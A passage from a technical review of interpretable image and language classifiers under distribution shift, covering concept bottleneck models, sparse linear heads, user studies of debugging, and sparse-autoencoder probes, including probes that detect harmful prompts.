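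In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) compared a concept-based detector with standard ones on the same backbone, but the model was dense. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents features as a combination of a few active units, and treated these units as concepts. For each image, they added to the features the direction of the 20 concepts most typical of the predicted class, then measured how much that class's score rose. A familiar image already contains those concepts, so its score should rise less than an unfamiliar image's.

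| Detector, AUROC | Retinal scans | Colon tissue | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept perturbation | 0.937 | 0.953 | 0.796 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.841 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.518 | 0.922 | 0.510 |

The concept-based detector was the best of 13 on the retinal and tissue images, though on tissue it led the runner-up by only 0.006. On endoscopy images, Mahalanobis distance was better. Chhetri and colleagues suggest that 2,400 endoscopy images were too few for learning good concepts. So concepts can help detect unfamiliar images, but here they were added to a dense model that kept all its features.

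### Predicting a wrong answer

Work on predicting individual errors mostly measures how uncertain the concept scores are. *ReCAP* (2026) withholds any concept prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold for that concept, which leaves some concepts unscored. Withholding these predictions cut the error rate among the remaining ones from 23.3% to 9.6% on BrEaST, a breast ultrasound dataset, and from 8.2% to 2.7% on a white blood cell dataset.

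*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of uncertainty. The method trains several concept predictors and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the model needs more data. A separate output estimates how much human annotators would disagree about the image. Disagreement among the predictors was associated with wrong answers, while the separate output tracked ambiguity in the images. This distinction could help after a shift, since new training data can help the model handle images from an unfamiliar scanner but can't resolve an ambiguous shadow.

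Disagreement between whole models can serve the same purpose. The method in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) accepts an answer only when several different CBMs agree strongly enough. On AwA2's beaver images, it answered more often than methods that sample from a single model, and its answers were more accurate.

All these methods rely on wrong predictions being uncertain, whether they use one model or several. They miss confident mistakes, such as labelling the yellow-crowned jay's crown "blue", and several CBMs trained on the same birds may all make the same mistake. A second model with access to the image might catch it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used a vision-language model to check whether an image classifier's most active concepts fitted the image. They fitted less often for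 shifted images, particularly in the later layers. But the vision-language model may have learned the same associations from its own training data, as the CLIP-type models in the SUB test did.

### Shifts outside the vocabulary

A test on concept scores cannot detect a shift that leaves all the scores unchanged. If a linear concept layer computes 112 scores from 512 features, the features can change in at least 400 independent directions without affecting any score. A layer with 4,589 concepts on the same features may have no such directions, but the test must then check many more concepts.

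In a plain CBM, these undetected changes often do no harm. If the same birds move from meadows to beaches and every concept score stays the same, every prediction stays the same too. If the model has a bypass, its predictions can change anyway, and a monitor that checks only the concept scores will miss the problem.

Even a plain CBM can fail unnoticed if new inputs have familiar scores but a different correct label. The lesser goldfinch, like the American goldfinch, is a yellow bird with a black cap. If lesser goldfinches gradually replaced American ones in the photographs, the toy CBM would give them the same three scores and the wrong name. A dense model might detect the change from features such as the colour of the bird's back.

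Monitoring the images cannot detect every shift. If ornithologists split one species into two, the photographs stay the same but some old labels become wrong. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that detecting this kind of change requires new labels, so a developer would need to have a sample of recent images labelled from time to time.

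## Sparse decision layers and human debugging

Labels for a sample of recent images can show that a model's accuracy has fallen, but not which features the model relied on. A developer could look for those in the label head if it were short enough to read, but the head of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet combines 2,048 features for each of 1,000 classes. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the features of existing networks and replaced only the head, which they call the decision layer, with a sparse one. Unlike the concepts in a CBM, these features have no names, so a reader has to work out what each one responds to from word clouds, highlighted image regions or pictures synthesised to activate it strongly.

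### The elastic net

Wong and colleagues fit the sparse layer with the elastic net, a standard method from statistics. For a numerical target y, it finds the weights β and the constant β₀ that minimise

(1 / 2N) × Σ (x_i · β + β₀ − y_i)² + λ × [α × Σ |β_j| + ((1 − α) / 2) × Σ β_j²]

The first sum runs over the N training examples, where x_i holds the features of example i, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The rest is a penalty on the weights, where λ sets its strength and α divides it between the weights' absolute values and their squares. For classification, a classification loss replaces the squared error.

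The absolute-value term sets some weights to exactly 0 because it pulls large and small weights towards zero equally hard. A feature that improves the fit by less than this pull gets a weight of 0. The solver repeatedly subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every weight, stopping at 0. If that amount is 0.05, a weight of 0.25 becomes 0.20, and a weight of 0.03 becomes 0. The squared term shrinks the remaining weights a little more and makes closely correlated features enter the model together.

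The right λ depends on how much accuracy a developer will give up for a shorter list, so the solver computes a regularization path, a series of solutions for decreasing λ. It starts with λ large enough that every weight is 0, then lowers it over 100 values to a thousandth of its starting level, and more features enter along the way. From this path, Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. They also had to write a faster solver. On 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the usual software took nearly 13 hours, while their solver took 33 minutes on a graphics card.

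### How much a short list explains

On ImageNet, a sparse layer with 20 to 30 features per class scored 72.2%, compared with 74.0% for the dense layer on the same features. A developer could instead keep the dense layer and read only its largest weights. To compare the two options, Wong and colleagues tested each layer with only its top features for each class (the ten with the largest weights for images, and the top five for text), and then with only the remaining features.

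| Accuracy | Dense, all | Dense, top only | Dense, without top | Sparse, all | Sparse, top only | Sparse, without top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Places-10 (scenes) | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| Film reviews | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 82.5% | 82.3% | 50.0% |

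On ImageNet, the sparse layer keeps nearly all of its accuracy when limited to ten features, while the dense layer loses almost 16 points. On text, the dense layer does little better than guessing with only its top five features, so a person who read only those would learn almost nothing about the model.

Places-10 is an exception, because the dense layer's top ten features are enough on their own. But the other 2,038 features are nearly enough too, so a developer who deleted a spurious feature from the top ten might see no change in the model's behaviour. Sparsity also reduced accuracy the most on Places-10, by about 6 points.

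To test whether people can use such a list, Wong and colleagues showed annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk five randomly chosen features for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and asked which of three images the model would rate highest for that class. The annotators were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one; chance was 33.3%. The sparse layer's features may not be individually clearer, though. Five features are a good share of the sparse layer's 20 to 30 but a tiny share of the dense layer's 2,048, so even perfectly clear features would help little in predicting the dense layer's ratings.

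### Finding biases and explaining mistakes

The toxic-comment classifiers in the study use BERT, a language model. The first version had learned to treat mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and other researchers had trained a second version to remove this bias. With a sparse layer on the first version, these identity words made up 27% of the word clouds for the features that detect toxicity. In the second version, they no longer counted towards toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for the features that count against it.

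Wong and colleagues checked this by adding "christianity" to the end of comments that the second version had correctly labelled toxic. This changed the label to non-toxic for 74.4% of them. The model with the original dense layer labelled 62.2% of the same altered comments non-toxic, so it had the bias too, but the bias was harder to find by reading the weights.

Annotators looked at ImageNet images from two classes that strongly activated the same feature, described any pattern the images shared, and said whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. They found a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the dense one. Some of these patterns were shortcuts, such as a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". Pasting a fence or water into other photographs changed the sparse model's prediction to the expected class, and sometimes the dense model's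 too.

Individual mistakes were also easier to trace. For over 30% of the images that the sparse model misclassified, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. Annotators then saw the top features for the wrong class and the right class, without knowing which was which. They judged the wrong class's feature to be present in 71% of these images and the better match in 60%. With a random feature in its place, the figures were 17% and 11%. Many of the errors therefore had a cause that people could recognise, such as red tips that made an object look like maracas.

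These results are all evidence about debugging rather than robustness. The accuracy figures come from ordinary test data, and adding the word "christianity" misled the sparse model at least as often as the dense one.

### Sparse heads since 2021

CBMs now usually use sparse linear heads, and researchers have also fitted such heads to sparse autoencoder features. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* compares heads by their number of effective concepts, the average number of nonzero weights per class. Srivastava and colleagues, who defined this measure in 2024, recommend about five, whereas a post-hoc CBM for CIFAR-10 had about 50.

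Using very few concepts per class can greatly reduce accuracy. On ImageNet with CLIP, a linear CBM scored 62% with ten concepts per class, 41% with five and 28% with three. The Hoeffding model does better with few concepts (67%, 61% and 55%). It is still additive, so a reader can see what each concept contributes, but each concept score first passes through its own learned curve. A typical curve is flat, rises steeply around the score at which the concept becomes recognisable, and then flattens again.

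A short list of concepts can also contain errors that are easy to spot but hard to explain. On satellite images, a linear head with five concepts per class counted "streetlights and road signs" as evidence for "sea or lake". On CIFAR-10, 13 of the concepts that the linear head counted in favour of a class were clearly irrelevant, such as "feline" for frogs. Setting these 13 to zero lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%, so the head had relied on them. The Hoeffding model had only five such concepts, and removing them lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point.

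### Sparse and dense heads on shifted data

Few published experiments compare a sparse and a dense head on the same features under distribution shift. The closest evidence comes from last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks on Waterbirds and tested them on images of the same birds with the background intact and with it replaced by plain grey. A network trained on the standard version, where 95% of backgrounds match the bird, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% with the background and 93.7% without it. When every training background matched, the figures were 38.4% and 94.0%. The features therefore contained enough information about the birds, and the backgrounds caused most of the errors. Last-layer retraining keeps the features and refits only the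 head, on a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background is equally common.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated this with a ResNet-50 and looked at the new weights. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.9% to 92.6%, and 65% of the head's weights became zero, leaving about 700 features. On skin lesions, 96% became zero, leaving about 80. The shortcut there was a coloured patch that appeared in nearly half of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. On lesions without a patch, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8% for malignant lesions but fell from 94.3% to 77.7% for benign ones.

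The retraining also balanced the data, so these gains cannot be attributed to sparsity. A sparse head fitted to the original images would probably keep the background features, because they help predict the labels. The linear CBM in the Hoeffding comparison relied on backgrounds in much the same way. After training only on matching backgrounds, its head with ten concepts per class recognised 88% of waterbirds on water but 22% of waterbirds on land. Its accuracy on the shifted test set was 68% with ten concepts per class, 58% with five and 54% with three. These results provide no evidence that using fewer concepts protects against the shortcut, though using fewer also lowered accuracy on ordinary datasets. A proper test would fit dense and sparse heads to the same features and images, once with biased data and once with balanced data.

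The skin-lesion network also shows a limit to what any head can fix. Some of its features responded only to the patch, and retraining gave them a weight of zero. Others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. Retraining kept some of these mixed features, so the model could still react to patches. Le and colleagues base this on heat maps of individual images and warn that such maps may be inaccurate.

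### Removing a spurious concept on MetaShift

With named concepts, a developer can try to fix a shortcut without new data by setting the weight of the concept behind it to zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on ten MetaShift tasks with five classes each. In one, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but the test photographs of tables did not. They pruned the "dog" weight for the class "table", and in a second version they also scaled up the remaining positive weights to keep the total the same.

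Suppose the class "table" has a weight of 3 for dog, 2 for wood and 1 for legs. Pruning the dog weight removes half of the total of 6, which puts tables at a disadvantage against every other class. Rescaling doubles the other two weights to 4 and 2, which restores the total.

Pruning raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and adding rescaling raised it to 75.0%. Fine-tuning on images from the new setting raised it to 85.9%, so pruning and rescaling achieved almost half of that gain without any new images. In a model with a bypass, pruning and rescaling together gained only 5.6 points, because information about the dog could still get through the bypass.

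In these tests the experimenters knew which concept was spurious. To see whether people could find it, Yuksekgonul and colleagues recruited 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers and gave them nine tasks each. For each task, the interface listed the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. Users removed between three and four concepts on average and took about 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while removing the same number at random lowered it to 60.4%. The best choices, made with access to the test data, raised it to 74.0%. Every user improved the model on average, though only eight improved it in all nine tasks. The interface showed users only the affected class, which a developer would first have to find in practice.

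The Hoeffding study repeated the pruning on six MetaShift tasks in 2026, with ten concepts per class, and got a different result. Average accuracy over all five classes fell from 85.0% to 78.1% for the linear CBM and from 84.8% to 83.1% for the Hoeffding model. The linear model failed worst on the task where the training beds had cats on them and the test beds had dogs. Pruning the "cat" concept lowered its accuracy on beds from 78% to 0%, while the Hoeffding model's fell from 87% to 82%.

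The paper concludes that the linear head had relied entirely on the shortcut, which may be true, but 0% accuracy doesn't prove it. Pruning lowers the total for "bed" on every image, so another class can score higher even if the remaining concepts still indicate a bed. Rescaling corrects this problem, but the 2026 test used plain pruning.

Pruning also had less room to improve accuracy in 2026, because the models started at 85% on the shifted images, compared with 66% in 2022. It raised accuracy in only one of the twelve comparisons, by 0.4 points. The Hoeffding model's advantage is therefore that a careless edit does less damage. This doesn't show that pruning is a good way to handle this kind of shift.

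### Retraining after the removal

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to remove spurious concepts from a post-hoc CBM with roughly 10 to 30 concepts and from PIP-Net, whose 100 to 200 concepts are types of image patch. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts removed | Then ordinary retraining | Then CBDebug |
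|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |

Removal alone hurt the post-hoc CBM and slightly helped PIP-Net. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that a model with few concepts has little left to use once the shortcut is gone. This explanation would also fit the collapse in the Hoeffding study.

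People reviewed the concepts the model was using at the time, but ordinary retraining introduced new shortcuts. The original head's top five concepts for "waterbird" included beach, harbour and lake. After people removed the background concepts and the head was retrained on the same biased images, "water" entered the top five for "waterbird" and "bamboo" entered the top five for "landbird".

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, also uses people's choices to change the training data. It first records how strongly each training image activates the removed concepts. It then shuffles the labels among the images and trains a classifier to tell real pairs of label and concept scores from shuffled ones. If the classifier gives an image a probability η of being from the shuffled set, the image gets the weight η / (1 − η) in retraining.

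This gives more weight to rare combinations. In the standard version of Waterbirds, 23% of the training images show waterbirds and 74% have land backgrounds, so shuffling would put a waterbird on land in about 17% of the pairs. The actual share is 1.2%. With a perfect classifier, each image of a waterbird on land would have a weight of about 15, while each image of a waterbird on water would have a weight of 0.27. The method also alters some low-weight images by mixing in a picture of a removed concept, such as bamboo, without changing the label.

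After this, the post-hoc CBM's top five concepts for both classes described only birds. The accuracy gains are large but unreliable. On Waterbirds, the post-hoc CBM's result had a standard deviation of 16 points across sessions, and reweighting without the altered images did slightly better, at 55.6%.

A language model could also replace the human reviewers for the post-hoc CBM. Using the language model's choices, CBDebug reached 58.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. On the CelebA face dataset, it raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

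The dense network in Le and colleagues' experiment reached 92.6% on the worst Waterbirds group. That network had a different backbone, and its retraining needed a set of images with known backgrounds, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The result does suggest that a developer with such a set can repair a dense head without interpreting it. Concept-level debugging is more useful when nobody has labelled the shortcut or knows what it is.

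### Do people notice when a clear model is wrong?

The debugging studies asked people to look for faults in a model, whereas people who use a model to make decisions have to notice when a particular answer is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps them do that, in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total.

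The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model. For some, the model had two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it had eight. Half of each group could see the weights, and the other half saw only the predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, in nearly every case, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the experimenters presented the model. For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

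People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, which agrees with the simulation study by Wong and colleagues. But they followed the model no more closely than other participants did on typical apartments, where following it would have made them more accurate.

The last two apartments were unusual. Each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other, which the experimenters invented, had three. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predictions were much too high. This was visible in the weights, yet people who could see them corrected the prediction for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with 750 people and lower apartment prices gave the same result. On the two-bathroom apartment, people with no model made better estimates than people who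 had the model, whether or not they could see its weights.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload made people studying the weights overlook the unusual number of bathrooms. Two further experiments support this. When participants estimated every price before seeing the model, those with the clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the harm from transparency essentially disappeared, but the clear model still gave no advantage over the opaque one.

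The participants were lay people judging apartments, and only two of the test cases were unusual, both with too many bathrooms. Still, these apartments pose the same kind of problem as a blue jay with a yellow crown, because both combine familiar features in an unusual way. The results suggest that a readable model needs a separate warning about unusual inputs, because people may not notice them while reading the explanation.

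### Concept bottlenecks as decision support

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two similar studies with CBMs and a total of 705 participants. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the second, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species, with concepts such as "striped chest". Each CBM had six concepts. Every participant classified ten items, chosen so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two.

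In each study, one group had no help, and a second saw only the predicted label. A third also saw which concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could change those concepts and see how the prediction changed.

| Participants' accuracy | No help | Label only | Label and concepts | Concepts they could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

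On emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy by about the same amount. On sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but their lead over the label-only group could be due to chance. The groups that saw concepts also scored slightly higher than the model, which was 80% accurate.

The evidence that concepts help people catch errors is mixed. When the model misclassified an email, 68% of people who saw its concepts still gave the right answer, compared with 55% of those who saw only the label. This difference was barely significant, and the sparrow study found no significant difference on items the model got wrong.

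People tended to change the right concepts. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. On emails, where it is less obvious whether a concept applies, they changed 22% and 9%. People answered 88% of sparrow questions correctly when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none, but there was no such difference on emails.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Without them, the interactive group's accuracy on sparrows rises to 86%, significantly better than the label-only group's 79%. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose to interact may have been more motivated. They think this can't be the whole explanation, because leaving out people who never changed a concept made no difference on emails. But motivation might matter more on an unfamiliar task, so the comparison of the full groups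 is safer evidence.

The test items came from the same datasets as the training items, and Bogani and colleagues picked sparrow photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible. Shifted images would often be harder to read, as the noisy photographs in the simulated corrections were. But people might gain more from concepts when the model makes more mistakes. An earlier experiment that Bogani and colleagues review found some evidence of this, but it used the card game Blackjack and had only 13 people in each group.

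## Sparse autoencoder probes on shifted data

Wong and colleagues fitted sparse layers to a network's existing features, many of which respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, like the one Chhetri and colleagues used on medical images, rewrites these features as a much longer list of units, only a few of which are active for any one input. A classifier that uses a handful of these units is a readable bottleneck that people can add to a trained model, including a language model.

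### From activations to readable units

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of a few thousand numbers, its activations, and updates this vector layer by layer. The basic autoencoder takes one such vector x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc × x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec × z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, z holds the unit values, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. Training minimises

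‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ |z_i|

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second is the absolute-value penalty from the elastic net, which keeps most units at zero. Some newer versions instead keep only the k most active units and set the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one unit contributes to x̂, and together the columns form the autoencoder's dictionary.

Nobody labels the units during training. Afterwards, a second language model reads the passages that activate a unit most strongly and writes a description of it, such as "mentions of living rooms". The description is a guess and does not affect how the unit works.

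A sparse probe is a small classifier on a few of the sparse autoencoder's latent units. As with concept bottleneck models (CBMs), researchers hope it will rely less on spurious correlations than a linear probe on all the activations does. But the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ never matches the original activation x exactly, so some information is lost before it reaches the probe.

### Eight language tasks with shifted test sets

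Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran the broadest test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and judging grammar, and trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text.

The method averages each unit's activation over the positive training examples and over the negative ones, then keeps the k units with the largest absolute difference. In an invented example, a unit averages 6.0 on sentences that mention a living room and 0.2 on the rest, while a punctuation unit averages 3.1 and 3.0, so only the first is selected. But if most of the positive sentences ended in a full stop, the punctuation unit could be selected too, because the procedure uses only the training data. A logistic regression with an absolute-value penalty then learns a weight for each selected unit.

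For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to pick the best of five standard methods, then repeated the selection with sparse probes added. They chose sparse probes for 14 tasks, but average performance on ordinary test data fell slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared plain logistic regression on a language model's activations with a sparse probe from an autoencoder with about 131,000 units. They used eight tasks with shifted test sets of 300 examples each. Logistic regression did better overall, and the sparse probe was often clearly worse. Three of the test sets were in a different language from the training data, three changed how the names of historical figures were written or replaced the figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of a grammar test and a logical entailment test. The result comes from only eight tasks and one model, because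 they repeated their main experiments, but not this one, on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

### Why the living-room probe failed in French

Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations for the failures. The probes might use spurious units, or they might use relevant units that stop working on shifted text. To test which explanation was right, they took three tasks with poor results and built probes from the top eight units. They used one language model to describe the units and another, OpenAI's o1, to rank them by relevance. o1 was told to rank units low if they looked spurious given the shift. The researchers then removed units from the bottom of the ranking.

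Pruning from eight units to one raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for logical entailment. For recognising politicians, the main text reports that the AUROC "increases by 0.077", but then concludes that this task needs all eight units. The change was almost certainly a decrease, since the appendix also lists this as the task on which pruning failed.

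Even the two gains were small compared with the accuracy lost to the shift, so spurious units were not the main problem. The living-room task shows that a relevant unit could itself fail on shifted data. The task's best unit had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the unit responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The unit's description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", does not indicate that its response depends on the language.

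The descriptions were also unreliable for predicting which units would still work after the shift. The laboratory-equipment unit, which o1 ranked last, had an AUROC of 0.65 in French, about the same as the living-room unit at the other end of the ranking. With 300 examples, an AUROC in this range is uncertain by about 0.03, so the order of these two scores means little.

This diagnosis is still more specific than a linear probe normally allows, because it traces the failure to one unit and one missing language. The experimenters reached it by testing the unit on new inputs after they knew the probe had failed.

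### Answerable questions

A unit may also miss some of the contexts in which an abstract concept occurs. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied one such concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They trained probes on an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 using SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They then tested the probes on two other sets of passages (IDK and BoolQ), equations with known or unknown variables, and questions about the ages of celebrities and of people the model is unlikely to have heard of.

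On SQuAD, the best single units were about 80% accurate and the linear probe was about 90% accurate. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the linear probe fits a weight for every activation, while the unit probe fits only a scale and a threshold.

Neither the units nor the linear probe transferred reliably. At the later of the two layers tested, the linear probe and several units did well on equations. A few units matched the linear probe on IDK, but the units did badly on BoolQ. The linear probe did badly on celebrities, where a few units did considerably better. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD made most results worse.

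At the earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found better units for BoolQ, equations and celebrities than the ones the search on SQuAD had selected. Finding them required labelled examples from the new datasets, which a developer facing an unexpected shift would not have. Combining several of the SQuAD units raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not improve on the best single unit on the other datasets.

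### Harmful requests with new jailbreaks

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried sparse probes on a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. A harmful request still counts as harmful if it contains a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). Harmful-looking text is treated as harmless if the user only wants a word count.

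The training set had 4,046 prompts, including four jailbreaks and two harmless transformations such as word counting. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two new jailbreaks and two new transformations, such as repeating a text in capitals.

The linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar test prompts and 0.999 on shifted ones. Probes with a single unit could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 units were almost perfect on familiar prompts but worse on shifted ones. It is hard to tell how much worse, because the post describes the difference as distinct in its summary but the remaining gap as small in its detailed results.

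Part of the gap came from training the original autoencoders on general text, and fine-tuning them on chat conversations closed about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations x̂, which combine all the units. With the original autoencoder, this lowered performance by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on shifted ones. With the fine-tuned autoencoder, the drops were 0.002 and 0.039. The autoencoder therefore discards information that hardly matters on familiar prompts but matters more on shifted ones, so an ordinary validation set would not reveal the problem.

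The autoencoder's units helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the units that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences between the two sets before training any of the probes they report. The near-perfect linear probe may therefore be robust partly because the autoencoder helped clean its training data.

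Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A punctuation unit separated the two well because the AI text more often ended in a full stop. They later found the same flaw without an autoencoder, by running the logistic regression over millions of tokens of other text and seeing where it responded most. In a post about the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the two lead authors say that the units made such flaws considerably easier to find. They also doubt that the simpler method would work when the spurious feature is only the second or third most important.

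### What a fair test of readability would be

Smith and colleagues concluded they should give fundamental work on autoencoders lower priority, citing several negative results besides their own. In the comments, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to part of their reasoning. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not make sparse probes generalise much better, so the experiment mainly tests whether classifiers are more robust when they depend on few concepts. A fairer test would let people use their understanding of the units to choose which ones to include.

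A co-author replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that a large one suggests the units don't capture the right concepts. The post leaves two explanations open. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts poorly or missed some.

Kantamneni and colleagues' pruning is close to the test that Marks proposes, but uses a language model in place of a person. It produced small gains on two of three tasks. Marks's example is a classifier that predicts people's occupations from biographies and had learned to rely on gender. Removing the gender units corrected this without any new labels. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, and Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive. However, deleting words is only possible when the spurious concept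 is tied to particular words.

### Autoencoders on image features

Results on images look more favourable at first. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the features of three image networks, using ImageNet's training images. They fitted linear classifiers to the autoencoder units and, for comparison, to the original features. The four shifted test sets use ImageNet classes. V2 has newly collected photographs, Sketch has pencil drawings, A has photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, and R has paintings, cartoons and sculptures. The last column of the table shows the average result across these four sets.

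| Features | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2% | 75.0% | 62.2% | 58.2% | 75.2% | 67.6% |
| DINOv2, autoencoder | 83.8% | 75.5% | 63.4% | 61.8% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 70.2% | 53.5% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 55.8% |
| CLIP, autoencoder | 81.9% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 39.6% | 55.8% | 55.4% |
| ResNet | 80.1% | 68.6% | 28.8% | 5.0% | 27.3% | 32.4% |
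| ResNet, autoencoder | 78.3% | 66.4% | 25.4% | 2.6% | 23.2% | 29.4% |

The autoencoder helped in five of Olson and colleagues' twelve comparisons on shifted data, and the average across the shifted datasets fell for all three networks. These figures support a weaker claim than the one they make, which is that autoencoder features generalise better than the originals, with ResNet as the exception, a result they call striking. DINOv2 gained 3.6 points on the adversarially chosen photographs but lost 8.8 on artistic images. CLIP gained about as much on V2 as on ordinary ImageNet, so its V2 gain reflects better classification in general more than greater robustness to shift.

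The baseline may also be too weak. Olson and colleagues trained every classifier with the same settings and say that more tuning might raise scores on the original features.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in their backbones, in what the autoencoders learned from and in how many units the classifiers use.

| Study | Backbone | Autoencoder's training data | Units in the classifier | Shifted result |
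|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | General text | A small selection | Often below the linear probe |
| Heindrich and colleagues | Gemma 2, instruction-tuned | General text | Mostly one | Uneven for both kinds of probe |
| Smith and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | General text, then chat | 1 to 50 | Below the linear probe |
| Olson and colleagues | DINOv2, CLIP, ResNet | The classifier's own training images | All | Better in 5 of 12 comparisons |

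The number of units is probably the most important difference. For DINOv2, the image classifier combines 12,288 units, eight times the number of original features. It therefore loses much less information than a 20-unit probe, and the ReLU step lets it draw boundaries that a linear probe on the original features cannot. But it has too many units for a person to read. The gains on images are evidence that autoencoder units can be useful features, but they provide little evidence about whether a short, readable list of them is robust.

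Training data matters too. Olson and colleagues suspect that training the image autoencoders on the same images as the classifiers made the classes easier to fit. The gain from chat data in DeepMind's experiment also suggests that training data has an effect. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025), autoencoders trained only on medical text used more of their units for medical concepts than autoencoders trained on broad text. Specialised training could make an autoencoder less suitable for data outside its domain. DINOv2's loss on artistic images would fit that explanation, but its small gain on sketches would not.

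The ResNet backbone was trained only on ImageNet, and its autoencoder made every result worse. An autoencoder can reorganise a network's features but can't add general features that the network never learned.

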